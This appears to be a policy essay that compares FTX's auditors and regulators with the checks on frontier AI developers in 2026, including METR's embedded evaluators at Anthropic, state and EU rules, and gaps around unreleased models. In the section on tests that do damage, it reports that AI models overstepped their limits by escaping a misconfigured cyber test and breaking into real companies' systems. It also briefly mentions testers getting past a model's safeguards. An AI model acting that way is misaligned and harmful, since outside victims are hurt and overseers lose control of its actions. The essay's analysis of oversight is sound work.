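Armanino, a Californian firm, audited FTX US. Prager Metis audited the Bahamas exchange, where most of the missing money had been. Thomson Reuters' *Prager Metis Settles SEC Charges for Faulty FTX Audits* (2024) describes Prager Metis as relatively obscure until then. Nobody audited Alameda. Bankman-Fried owned most of it, so it was not a subsidiary of either exchange, and their accounts did not have to include its assets or debts. American law generally doesn't require a private trading firm to be audited.

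An audit of annual accounts also covers less than most customers would expect. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's finances on the last day of its year. At a private company, she does not normally give an opinion on controls, such as limits on who can move customers' money. Ray told the bankruptcy court that the balance sheets he inherited left out what the exchanges owed customers in crypto. A reader of accounts like that could not find a shortfall by comparing what the exchanges held with what they owed. The last audited year ended in December 2021, months before Alameda's lenders asked for their money back.

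A careful auditor should still have asked about Alameda, because dealings between two companies with the same owner are a well-known danger. The SEC (2024) alleged that Prager Metis misrepresented its compliance with auditing standards in two reports on FTX between February 2021 and April 2022. According to the complaint, the firm did not properly consider whether it had the skill and staff for the job, or understand the extra risk that came from Alameda. CFO Brew's *SEC settlement airs dirty laundry of former FTX auditor Prager Metis* (2024) described an engagement partner who "fundamentally did not understand" the client's risks, and working papers that apparently nobody had reviewed.

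The SEC called this "negligence-based fraud", which means it did not accuse Prager Metis of knowing about the theft. The firm agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to FX News Group's *Prager Metis to pay $1.95M to settle SEC charges*. It also had to hire a consultant to review its procedures and accept limits on new audit clients.

The rest of the $1.95 million settled an earlier case about independence. The SEC said that Prager Metis's contracts for more than 200 engagements included clauses requiring clients to cover some of the firm's losses (Thomson Reuters' *Securities Regulator Charges Accounting Firm Prager Metis with Widespread Auditor Violations* (2023)). An auditor with that protection has less to lose from a careless report, and the firm did not qualify as independent of those clients under federal law.

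### What makes a clean report worth having

How far others can rely on an examiner depends largely on who appoints her, who pays her, what she may see, who receives her findings, and what happens if they are bad. FTX chose and paid its auditors, who examined the exchanges but not Alameda. Their reports went to FTX, which could show them to investors. If they had refused to approve the accounts, FTX could have dropped them and looked for another firm, and no regulator was expecting their report.

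Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 developers have a serious problem. An examiner finds 80 percent of these problems, reports every one she finds and raises no false alarms. She gives clean reports to the 90 sound developers and to 2 of the others. A developer with a clean report then has about a 2 percent chance (2 in 92) of having a serious problem.

If she is afraid of losing clients and keeps quiet about half of what she finds, she reports four problems and misses or hides six, so the chance rises to 6 in 96, or about 6 percent. It rises by the same amount if she is honest but the companies show her only half of the places where problems could be. More independence would not help in the second case, and more access would help only partly in the first.

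The examiner's unfavorable reports are as reliable as before in both cases. Someone who depends on a company has no obvious reason to invent problems, so an overseer can usually trust a friendly examiner's criticism but should be more careful with her praise.

### The checks on AI developers in December 2026

The table applies the five questions to FTX's main auditor and to the arrangements for AI. The two California rows describe bills as their sponsors proposed them in 2025.

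| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who pays | What the examiner may see | Who gets the findings | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prager Metis at FTX | FTX | FTX | The exchange's books, not Alameda's | FTX, and investors if FTX showed them | The auditor could refuse to approve the accounts |
| Invited evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | The developer | Donors or the developer | What the developer agrees to share | The developer, and often the public in part | The developer decides |
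| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from donations | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, with exceptions | Anthropic, and the public after redactions | METR can publish; Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI's matching pledge | OpenAI | Unclear | Employee-like access, if it matches Anthropic's | Unclear | Unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Taxpayers | Models that developers agree to share | The developer and government, and the public in part | It can warn but not block |
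| US testing through CAISI and the June order | The American government | Taxpayers | New models for about a month before release, if the developer agrees | The developer and government, and the public in part | The testers can warn but not block |
| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Not specified | A committee of the developer's board | The committee sees that the company fixes it; no penalty |
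| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | No audits until 2028 | No audits until 2028 | No audits until 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The developer, from private bodies the state approves | Presumably the developer | What the body requires for a certificate | The body, which reports to the state | The developer can lose its certificate |
| California AB 1405 | Whoever hires the auditor | Whoever hires the auditor | Left to the contract | The client | The public can report a bad auditor to the state |
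| EU AI Office | The European Commission | EU taxpayers | Documents, the model and its source code, on demand | The Commission | Orders to fix, restrict or recall a model, and fines |

Only the EU's AI Office has a clear legal right to examine a developer without its consent. The AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the office, demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, and send in independent experts. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office still needs enough skilled staff to know what to ask for. Prager Metis's trouble auditing FTX suggests that access is of limited use to an examiner who does not understand the business.

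The British and American institutes depend on developers' consent. They ran their first joint test in 2024, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model completed 90 percent of the non-expert hacking tasks and 36 percent of the apprentice-level ones. The testers also used tricks to get "answers that should have been prevented". Anthropic had released the model about four weeks before the institutes published these results, so the public report came too late to affect the release, though nothing suggests that the release was a mistake.

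President Trump's order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), one industry adviser said the president delayed signing that version after complaints from the industry, including David Sacks. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the order's voluntary framework as a continuation of the 2023 White House commitments.

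The accord of 29 September is about one page long, and the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and a board committee to receive the reports.

That phrase makes the company's own intentions the standard, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as intended. The quoted text does not require the company to publish the report or send it to an official, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path to a standard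 for self-regulation but thought it left questions open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves". The board committee is a real improvement on FTX, which had no independent board, but it would be more useful to outsiders if someone outside the company also received the reports.

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual audits from 2028. California's SB 813 would have the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and in its 2025 form it offered certified companies a defence against some lawsuits. That defence is a large reward for passing, and if developers could choose among several bodies, each would have a reason to make its certification easy to get. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give the public somewhere to report auditors'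 misconduct, but it would not require developers to have an audit.

### The METR staff inside Anthropic

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They may not see customers' data, confidential legal advice or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, as evaluators may also work for other developers. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. The six also keep their work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

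Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR can publicly object without revealing what it removed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. An overseer should check which tier an evaluator is in before drawing conclusions from what its report leaves out.

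OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* noted. Amodei's November essay says the White House accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". This somewhat overstates the accord, which asks for an outside auditor or evaluator but doesn't mention ongoing access close to an employee's.

The embedded team does not appear to have published a report yet. METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that this work began well before the new arrangement and was separate from it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)), though some readers took the reports for its first results. The reports are nevertheless the best evidence so far of what METR can do with deep access.

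In the longer report, METR estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It worked on the report from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is not the same as the company's (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

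Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was 1.9 times, because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, whose training ended between July and October. The two estimates are close enough that the card was not badly misleading, but an evaluator with access only to public models would have missed the difference.

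Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish conceded that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is plausible, but a company would give the same reason if the details were merely embarrassing, and readers, unlike METR, can't tell which is the case.

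The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold the company had set for itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but spoke for herself, went further after reading her colleagues' work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes her as writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety framework looked already crossed.

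### Is METR independent?

In September, two days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as an example, the writer Kevin Bass called for a congressional investigation. Bass (2026) claimed that METR depends on Anthropic's share price. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and moved his shares into a non-profit. Bass wrote that these shares were worth more than $7.7 billion and dominate the foundation that supports METR's funders. He concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

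In August 2026 Sacks extended his broader charge of regulatory capture to the idea of an industry body that reviews models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. If Bass is right about METR, a developer could support strict outside review because it expects its friends to be the reviewers.

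The financial claim is the weakest part of Bass's charge. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats Bass's claims without verifying them, but it gives the figures needed to check some. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, 0.8 percent is $7.7 billion, so Bass's number is an upper limit. The latest tax filing from Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, reports $10.1 billion in assets and does not list Anthropic by name. The head of Coefficient Giving, which advises on Moskovitz's donations, said the shares had not gone to his organisation.

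METR states that it refuses funding from Anthropic and every other AI developer, though developers give it large amounts of free use of their models. If its statement is true, the claim that METR is literally on AI developers' payroll is wrong. METR also announced $71 million in new commitments from donors over six months. A donor can still own something whose value depends on what a grantee says. METR could address most of this concern by publishing each large donor's name and holdings in AI companies.

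The personal ties are better documented. The New York Post reported, in an account repeated by The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, then led by Paul Christiano, who had worked with Dario Amodei at OpenAI and shared a house with him. In 2022 the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving recommended about $1.5 million for that centre. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to stand aside.

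That comparison is fair, but very few people can assess a frontier model's training, and most of them know each other. A strict rule against friendships between examiners and developers would leave an overseer with examiners like Prager Metis, which had no such friendships but did not understand FTX. METR should instead keep anyone with a close personal tie to Anthropic off the Anthropic team, and say publicly that it has done so.

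METR's record is also some evidence of its independence, because it has made the kind of criticism that a captive examiner would tend to leave out. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

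Bass can explain the November findings, because he thinks frightening reports help Anthropic by making its products seem powerful. But if reassuring and alarming reviews both prove capture, no METR report could count against his theory. thezvi also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before it saw the data. The February criticism is harder to fit to the theory, since it was only that Anthropic had argued its case badly.

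Gyges's objection about authority is stronger than the objections about money or friends. Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. The company chose its examiner, wrote the exceptions and provides the laptops. By Clubic's account, Anthropic itself requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, and METR meets the second requirement only on a loose reading. The team of six is also very small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with documents. These problems don't depend on METR's character and would apply equally to a replacement.

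### When the test does the damage

An examiner can also cause harm. Developers hire security companies to find out whether a model can break into computer systems. These companies normally build an isolated network with invented companies as targets and tell the model to attack them. If the network isn't fully isolated, the model may break into other people's systems.

In 2026, a misconfiguration in tests by Irregular, a contractor that several frontier developers use, gave the models a route out of the test, and they reached real companies. Anthropic then gave METR eight weeks to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into outside systems, and offered more time if needed.

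Prager Metis allegedly did not look hard enough, whereas Irregular's tests did harm because they were realistic and not contained well enough. This kind of harm can happen without anyone being dishonest. The victims had not hired Irregular and could not have known about the test, so they had no chance to ask about its safeguards. A developer's list of outside testers is therefore not proof of safety by itself. An overseer should ask who checks a tester's network before a dangerous test starts, who can stop the test, and who must tell the victims if it goes wrong.

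### Better ways to choose and pay examiners

The best evidence on choosing examiners comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to be audited every year, and each one chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of several hundred factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

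The researchers reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, though the true readings were often above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on auditors to underreport it.

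The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. It also depended on a second engineer being able to measure the same chimney. In AI, a second evaluator can rerun a test on the same model and compare the results, but she can't check a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low in the same way. Random checks would make evaluators more careful about test results but do little for judgements of that kind.

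**Assignment by a regulator** would stop developers from choosing examiners they like, and is the change that most directly answers Gyges. It requires a list of qualified examiners, which would be short for frontier models, and an agency able to judge them. Sacks would object that developers will have to wait in a queue. An agency can avoid most of the queue by assigning an examiner to each company for a fixed period, as bank supervisors do, instead of making a new assignment for each model.

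Pooled fees already fund part of American bank supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which keeps examiners inside the largest national banks, is funded mainly by charges on all the banks it supervises. A bank cannot lower its charge by driving its examiners away. Industry would also fund the standards body Hassabis has proposed. Pooling stops an examiner's income from depending on whether one company is satisfied, but the industry as a whole can still press for lower fees, so the law should set the charge.

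Listed American companies must change the partner who leads their audit every five years. Rotation limits friendships between auditors and the companies they check, but it also loses knowledge of the company. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, changed its mind several times about what might slow the company's progress, and finished with little confidence in its answer. A newcomer would probably need months to reach the same point. Each year, replacing a third of the team that checks an AI developer would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole team at once.

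**Liability.** Prager Metis's penalty for the FTX audits was less than a hundredth of one percent of the roughly $8 billion missing, though an FTX investor also sued the firm, according to Accounting Today's *Prager Metis to pay $1.95M for FTX audits, independence violations*. Larger penalties would make evaluators more careful, but no non-profit could take the work if it had to pay for every harm a model later caused. A better rule would make evaluators liable for negligence, such as claiming to have run a test they had not run or leaving a test network open to the internet. It would also forbid the kind of clause Prager Metis put in its contracts.

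*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because buyers look at the ratings. The paper also proposes letting outside bodies run developers' private tests and publish the results without the questions. When companies take the same tests, readers can compare them and easily notice a missing result, but developers can also train their models for a fixed public test.

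Publishing an examiner's findings does not replace a regulator who can act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from the Federal Reserve. The examiners had legal access to the bank, had no commercial tie to it, and had documented the problems, but supervisors did not make the bank fix them in time. An AI examiner's findings need a deadline for fixing each problem and an official who can penalize the developer for missing it.

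That official should also get the full report. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish promptly and be open about redactions. These steps would help the public, but a government office could also receive the unredacted version, under the secrecy rules that already cover bank examinations. McCandlish defended the redactions because of what competitors might learn, but they would learn nothing from a copy that stayed with the regulator.

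## Can an AI developer choose its overseer, as FTX did?

A regulator can act on an examiner's report only if she has authority over the company it describes. FTX had a lot of influence over which regulators had that authority. It ran its main exchange from the Bahamas and bought businesses that already held licences elsewhere. When the group collapsed, its companies in the Bahamas, Japan, the United States and Cyprus had the same owner but operated under different rules, so what happened to their customers is some evidence of which rules worked.

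### Four companies with one owner

The Bahamas wanted to attract crypto businesses. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas hoped to help turn the country into an international centre for financial technology, and it compared the rules of 13 other jurisdictions while preparing its own, according to its 2023 publication *The Bahamas' Approach to the Regulation of Digital Asset Businesses*. The legal publisher Chambers reports that the resulting law, passed in 2020, attracted many exchanges, the largest of which was FTX. A separate statute covered custody licences. FTX Digital Markets, FTX's Bahamian company, also had its own policy promising to keep customers' assets separate.

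On 10 November 2022 the Securities Commission of The Bahamas suspended the licence of FTX Digital Markets and asked a court to wind the company up. Cambridge (2024), in *Twenty-Third Affidavit of Kevin Cambridge*, told the court on behalf of the three liquidators that the company had commingled its assets and debts with those of its parent in Antigua. A year later Cambridge (2025), in *Twenty-Eighth Affidavit of Kevin Cambridge*, described them as "so hopelessly commingled" with the rest of the group that nobody could work out which company owed a given customer. Customers owed less than $50,000 received their first payments on 18 February 2025, and those owed more waited until May. By December 2025 the liquidators had paid about $444 million of the $787 million in claims they had accepted. The money came from a pool shared with the American bankruptcy, so the payments do not show that the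 Bahamian company had kept customers' assets safe.

Japan had already seen two of the largest crypto thefts, at the exchanges Mt. Gox and Coincheck, and had tightened its law after each. An exchange must keep at least 95 percent of customers' crypto offline, put customers' cash in a trust, and have an auditor check that both are separate from the exchange's own assets (Amaya, 2022, *Regulating the crypto assets landscape in Japan*). As FTX collapsed, Japanese officials suspended its local subsidiary and ordered it to keep its assets in the country, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Administrative Actions against FTX Japan, Inc* (2022).

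FTX Japan reopened withdrawals on 21 February 2023, according to The Block's *FTX Japan to resume crypto and fiat withdrawals on Feb. 21* (2023). Bloomberg's *FTX Unit in Japan Becomes First to Resume Customer Withdrawals* reports that it was the first FTX business to return customers' money. Unlike customers of the main exchange, its customers got back the tokens themselves, and the price of bitcoin had risen by more than 40 percent since the bankruptcy. CoinGeek's *FTX Japan resumes withdrawals, shows regulations can protect investors* credits the Japanese rules, which it says the subsidiary had followed. CoinGeek is a trade site that had probably not seen the books, but the withdrawals are good evidence that most of the assets were there.

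LedgerX, the American derivatives exchange, had the closest supervision of the four. Markets Media's *CFTC has feet on the ground at LedgerX* lists the conditions the CFTC attached to its licence. LedgerX had to keep customers' assets separate, prove that it had them, and hold a year's operating capital in a reserve that it could not spend, pledge or invest. The agency examined it monthly, quarterly and annually. Blockworks' *CFTC Commissioner* reported that LedgerX could offer only fully collateralised contracts, so customers had to put up the most they could lose before they traded.

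More than 130 FTX entities filed for bankruptcy, by the CFTC's count, but LedgerX did not. Kristin Johnson, a CFTC commissioner, said that to the agency's knowledge not one dollar of LedgerX customers' assets had been compromised, though she was praising her own agency's work. The Senate Agriculture Committee's hearing record, *Why Congress Needs to Act*, also calls LedgerX the "one exception" in the story, but the committee was then considering a bill to give the CFTC more power. The best evidence is that Ray left LedgerX out when he put almost everything else into bankruptcy.

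The European company, FTX EU, falls somewhere in between. FTX entered Cyprus by buying a firm that already had an investment licence, according to FX News Group's *CySEC recalls CIF license suspension of Backpack EU (formerly FTX EU)*. European law required the firm to keep clients' cash in separate accounts. After the collapse, FTX EU said in a statement published by Investment International that customers could withdraw this cash "subject to sufficiency of funds". The offer applied only to people who had opened accounts through the European website after 7 March 2022, according to Finance Magnates' *FTX EU Withdrawals to Go 'Swiftly', CySEC Says*.

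In Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus regulator helps failed crypto exchange FTX investors* (2023), the chairman of the Cypriot regulator welcomed the return of clients' money that spring, but some customers were still waiting two years later. Backpack, a crypto company that had bought FTX EU earlier in 2025, took over the repayments in May and later said it had completed them, according to CBN. The former FTX EU also paid €200,000 to settle possible breaches of its organisational duties in the eight months before the collapse (FX News Group's *CySEC reaches €200k settlement with ex FTX EU*). The settlement does not establish that any money was missing.

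| Company | Rule on customers' assets | Were the assets there in November 2022? | When customers were paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX Digital Markets, Bahamas | Company policy promised separation; a separate statute licensed custody | No | From February 2025, out of a shared pool |
| FTX Japan | 95 percent of crypto offline, cash in trust, separation audited | Apparently yes | From February 2023 |
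| LedgerX, United States | Assets kept separate, with regular CFTC examinations | Yes, according to the CFTC | It never went bankrupt, so nobody had to wait for repayment |
| FTX EU, Cyprus | Clients' cash in separate accounts | Some cash was; the rest is unclear | From spring 2023 for some, from May 2025 for others |

### Why three of them did better

All four companies had official permission to operate, so a licence alone did not protect customers. Customers did best in Japan and at LedgerX, where the rules specified how the company had to hold their assets and someone from outside regularly checked. This suggests that an overseer of AI developers should ask what a licence requires and who checks compliance before relying on it.

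But four cases are very few, and they differed in more than their rules. The Bahamian company was part of the main exchange, which had more than a million customers. The other three were much smaller, and anyone looking for $8 billion would have gone to where the most money was held. LedgerX's customers could not trade with borrowed money, so no account there could fall billions of dollars below zero as Alameda's did on the main exchange.

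The three companies that did better were the three that FTX had bought. They came with controls that other people had built, and FTX had owned them for at most a little over a year. Bankman-Fried might have weakened those controls with more time. In Japan, the order to keep assets in the country may have helped as much as the rule on separating them, because it stopped anyone from moving them elsewhere in the group during the panic. None of the four was a company that FTX had built from nothing under strict rules, which would have been the fairest test.

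### Moving the company or its computers

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of FTX's American competitor Coinbase, wrote on the day of the bankruptcy that FTX had got away with so much partly because the Bahamas had very little oversight. He added that heavier American regulation would drive more crypto companies abroad (Washington Examiner's *Massive FTX failure sparks fresh calls for new crypto rules*). Both points suited his company, but both may be true. The second also worries AI regulators, since a developer could respond to a strict law by leaving.

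OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 shows how far such a threat can go. A charity controlled OpenAI, a Delaware company based in San Francisco. OpenAI wanted to give investors ordinary shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so they could have gone to court to stop it. That September, newspapers reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the state resisted. OpenAI said it had no such plans.

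On 28 October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan. The charity kept control of the new company's board and about 26 percent of its shares. Its safety committee kept the power to stop a model's release, and OpenAI promised to stay in California. The attorneys general could not have ordered an ordinary company to make these commitments, and they had leverage only because OpenAI had started as a charity. xAI, which Musk founded in Nevada as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), dropped that status in 2024. The members of OpenAI's safety committee also sit on the charity's board, so the settlement did not give either state an inspector.

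A developer can also put its computers in another country. In May 2025 OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, announced a data centre there that they planned to expand to one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Emirati officials, rather than American ones, can enter a building in Abu Dhabi. But the project needed Nvidia's chips, which require American export licences. The Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of the most advanced ones for G42 that November, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. So far, building abroad has meant that OpenAI must satisfy the Emirati government as well as the American one.

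The American government has less control over the models that run on those chips. Sending a model's weights abroad probably counts as exporting technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but in May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the rule that would have put weights on the list of controlled items.

### Changing the rules at home

Developers can also try to replace their overseer without relocating. Under the US Constitution, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Axios noted that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all want national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. Preemption could substitute one strong overseer for 50 possible ones, or leave developers with none if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them.

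The second version passed the House of Representatives in May 2025 as a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed it 99 to 1 on 1 July. In December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month. Congress has not passed a law to override the states, so this attempt to change overseers has failed so far, though it may have discouraged some states from writing stricter laws.

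A sandbox is a narrower way to escape a rule, in which a regulator suspends some requirements for a limited time so that a company can test a product under observation. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* describes the Bahamas' current treatment of crypto as a sandbox, and says that the industry largely sets the standards for which tokens an exchange may list. The Bahamas did replace its 2020 law after FTX collapsed, and its *Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, 2024* includes a section on exchanges that hold customers' assets.

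In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply to the White House for waivers from federal rules. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. Congress has not passed the bill. Utah already runs a smaller programme. In January 2026 it allowed Doctronic, a health company, to use AI to renew certain prescriptions without a doctor's approval each time, though doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

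Utah's condition lets the regulator learn from the doctors' reviews how often the AI makes mistakes, before the AI works alone. LedgerX's licence similarly allowed a new kind of business within narrow limits and under frequent examination. A ten-year waiver without comparable checks would be much closer to having no regulator.

### Rules that follow the customer

In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The code is only one way to show compliance with the Act, which applies to everyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. Meta therefore remained under the same law and the same regulator. By refusing to sign, it avoided the code's specific steps but had to convince the AI Office that its own measures were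 adequate.

A rule that applies to every company selling in a country is harder to avoid than one that applies only to companies based there. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs a developer $100 million a year and moving its headquarters abroad would cost $300 million. If the rule applies only to companies based in the country, moving pays for itself in three years. If it applies to every company that sells there, the developer can escape it only by giving up the market. If the developer makes $2 billion a year in that market, leaving would cost 20 times as much as complying.

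Japan used the same principle with FTX. Bankman-Fried could run his exchange from the Bahamas, but Japan required exchanges serving its residents to register in Japan and follow its rules on customer assets. Japanese law therefore protected customers in Japan, whatever the Bahamas required.

Companies do sometimes leave a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next models that could process images, because it found the regulation there unpredictable. A small country has less leverage than the EU, since a developer loses less by leaving.

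A rule tied to sales also protects buyers better than it protects outsiders. If a developer withdrew from Europe, a criminal elsewhere could still use its model to attack a European hospital. Japan's rule avoided this problem because it protected the exchange's own customers. For AI, a rule tied to sales works mainly by making a developer improve its safeguards for everyone to keep its European customers, and a developer with little business in Europe has less reason to do so.

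### Models that nobody sells

Internal deployment can escape both rules based on where a model is marketed and rules based on where its developer is located. A law that applies when a company puts a model on the market may not cover a model that only employees use. The preamble to the AI Act says that a model used purely for internal processes is not on the market, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A law that applies to companies based in a country could cover internal use, but legislators have mostly tied safety duties to release. Even if those duties covered internal use, a developer could run the model through an affiliate or a data centre in another country.

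California has closed part of this gap with SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials receive the company's own account, but the law does not give them a right to examine the models.

The gap matters because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models rose when METR included three unreleased models. An unreleased model can also do harm if it breaks into an outside company's systems during a test, as models did in Irregular's tests, or if someone steals its weights.

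Goldsmith Romero proposed that the CFTC be able to demand information about a registered exchange's unregulated affiliates, review their risks and, where necessary, limit them. This power would apply where trouble could spread from one company to the other, or where their interests conflicted. With it, an examiner who had found LedgerX in good order could also have asked how much Alameda owed customers of the main exchange.

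An unreleased model, a subsidiary that runs a data centre, or a contractor that does testing may fall outside the normal authority of an AI developer's overseer. Goldsmith Romero's condition about trouble spreading also makes sense for models. Developers use unreleased models to write code for the next public model, produce its training data and grade its answers, so a fault in an unreleased model could pass to the public one. A model with internet access could also harm outsiders directly. An overseer would have good reason to examine models like these, but much less reason to examine a small experiment on a computer with no outside connection.

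Developers would object that their unreleased models are their most valuable secrets, and that a vague power would let officials demand anything. The second objection is more serious, since secrecy rules can deal with much of the first. Goldsmith Romero herself wanted "appropriate conditions" on the CFTC's access. An AI law could list the conditions in advance. For example, it could allow access only when an unreleased model is more capable than any the company sells and more than a few employees use it.

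She also proposed that exchanges and their affiliates have separate staff and systems. This makes sense for an exchange and a trading firm whose interests conflict, but it would not work at an AI developer, which builds each model with the people, code and computers that it used for the last one. Separating staff and systems would be very expensive, and it would prevent the engineers who understood a new model best from working on its safeguards.

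### The order of June 2026

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, a few days after releasing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the letter did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its hundreds of millions of users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone. They were offline by midnight (R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*).

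On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6's launch to a small group of approved partners. Altman said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

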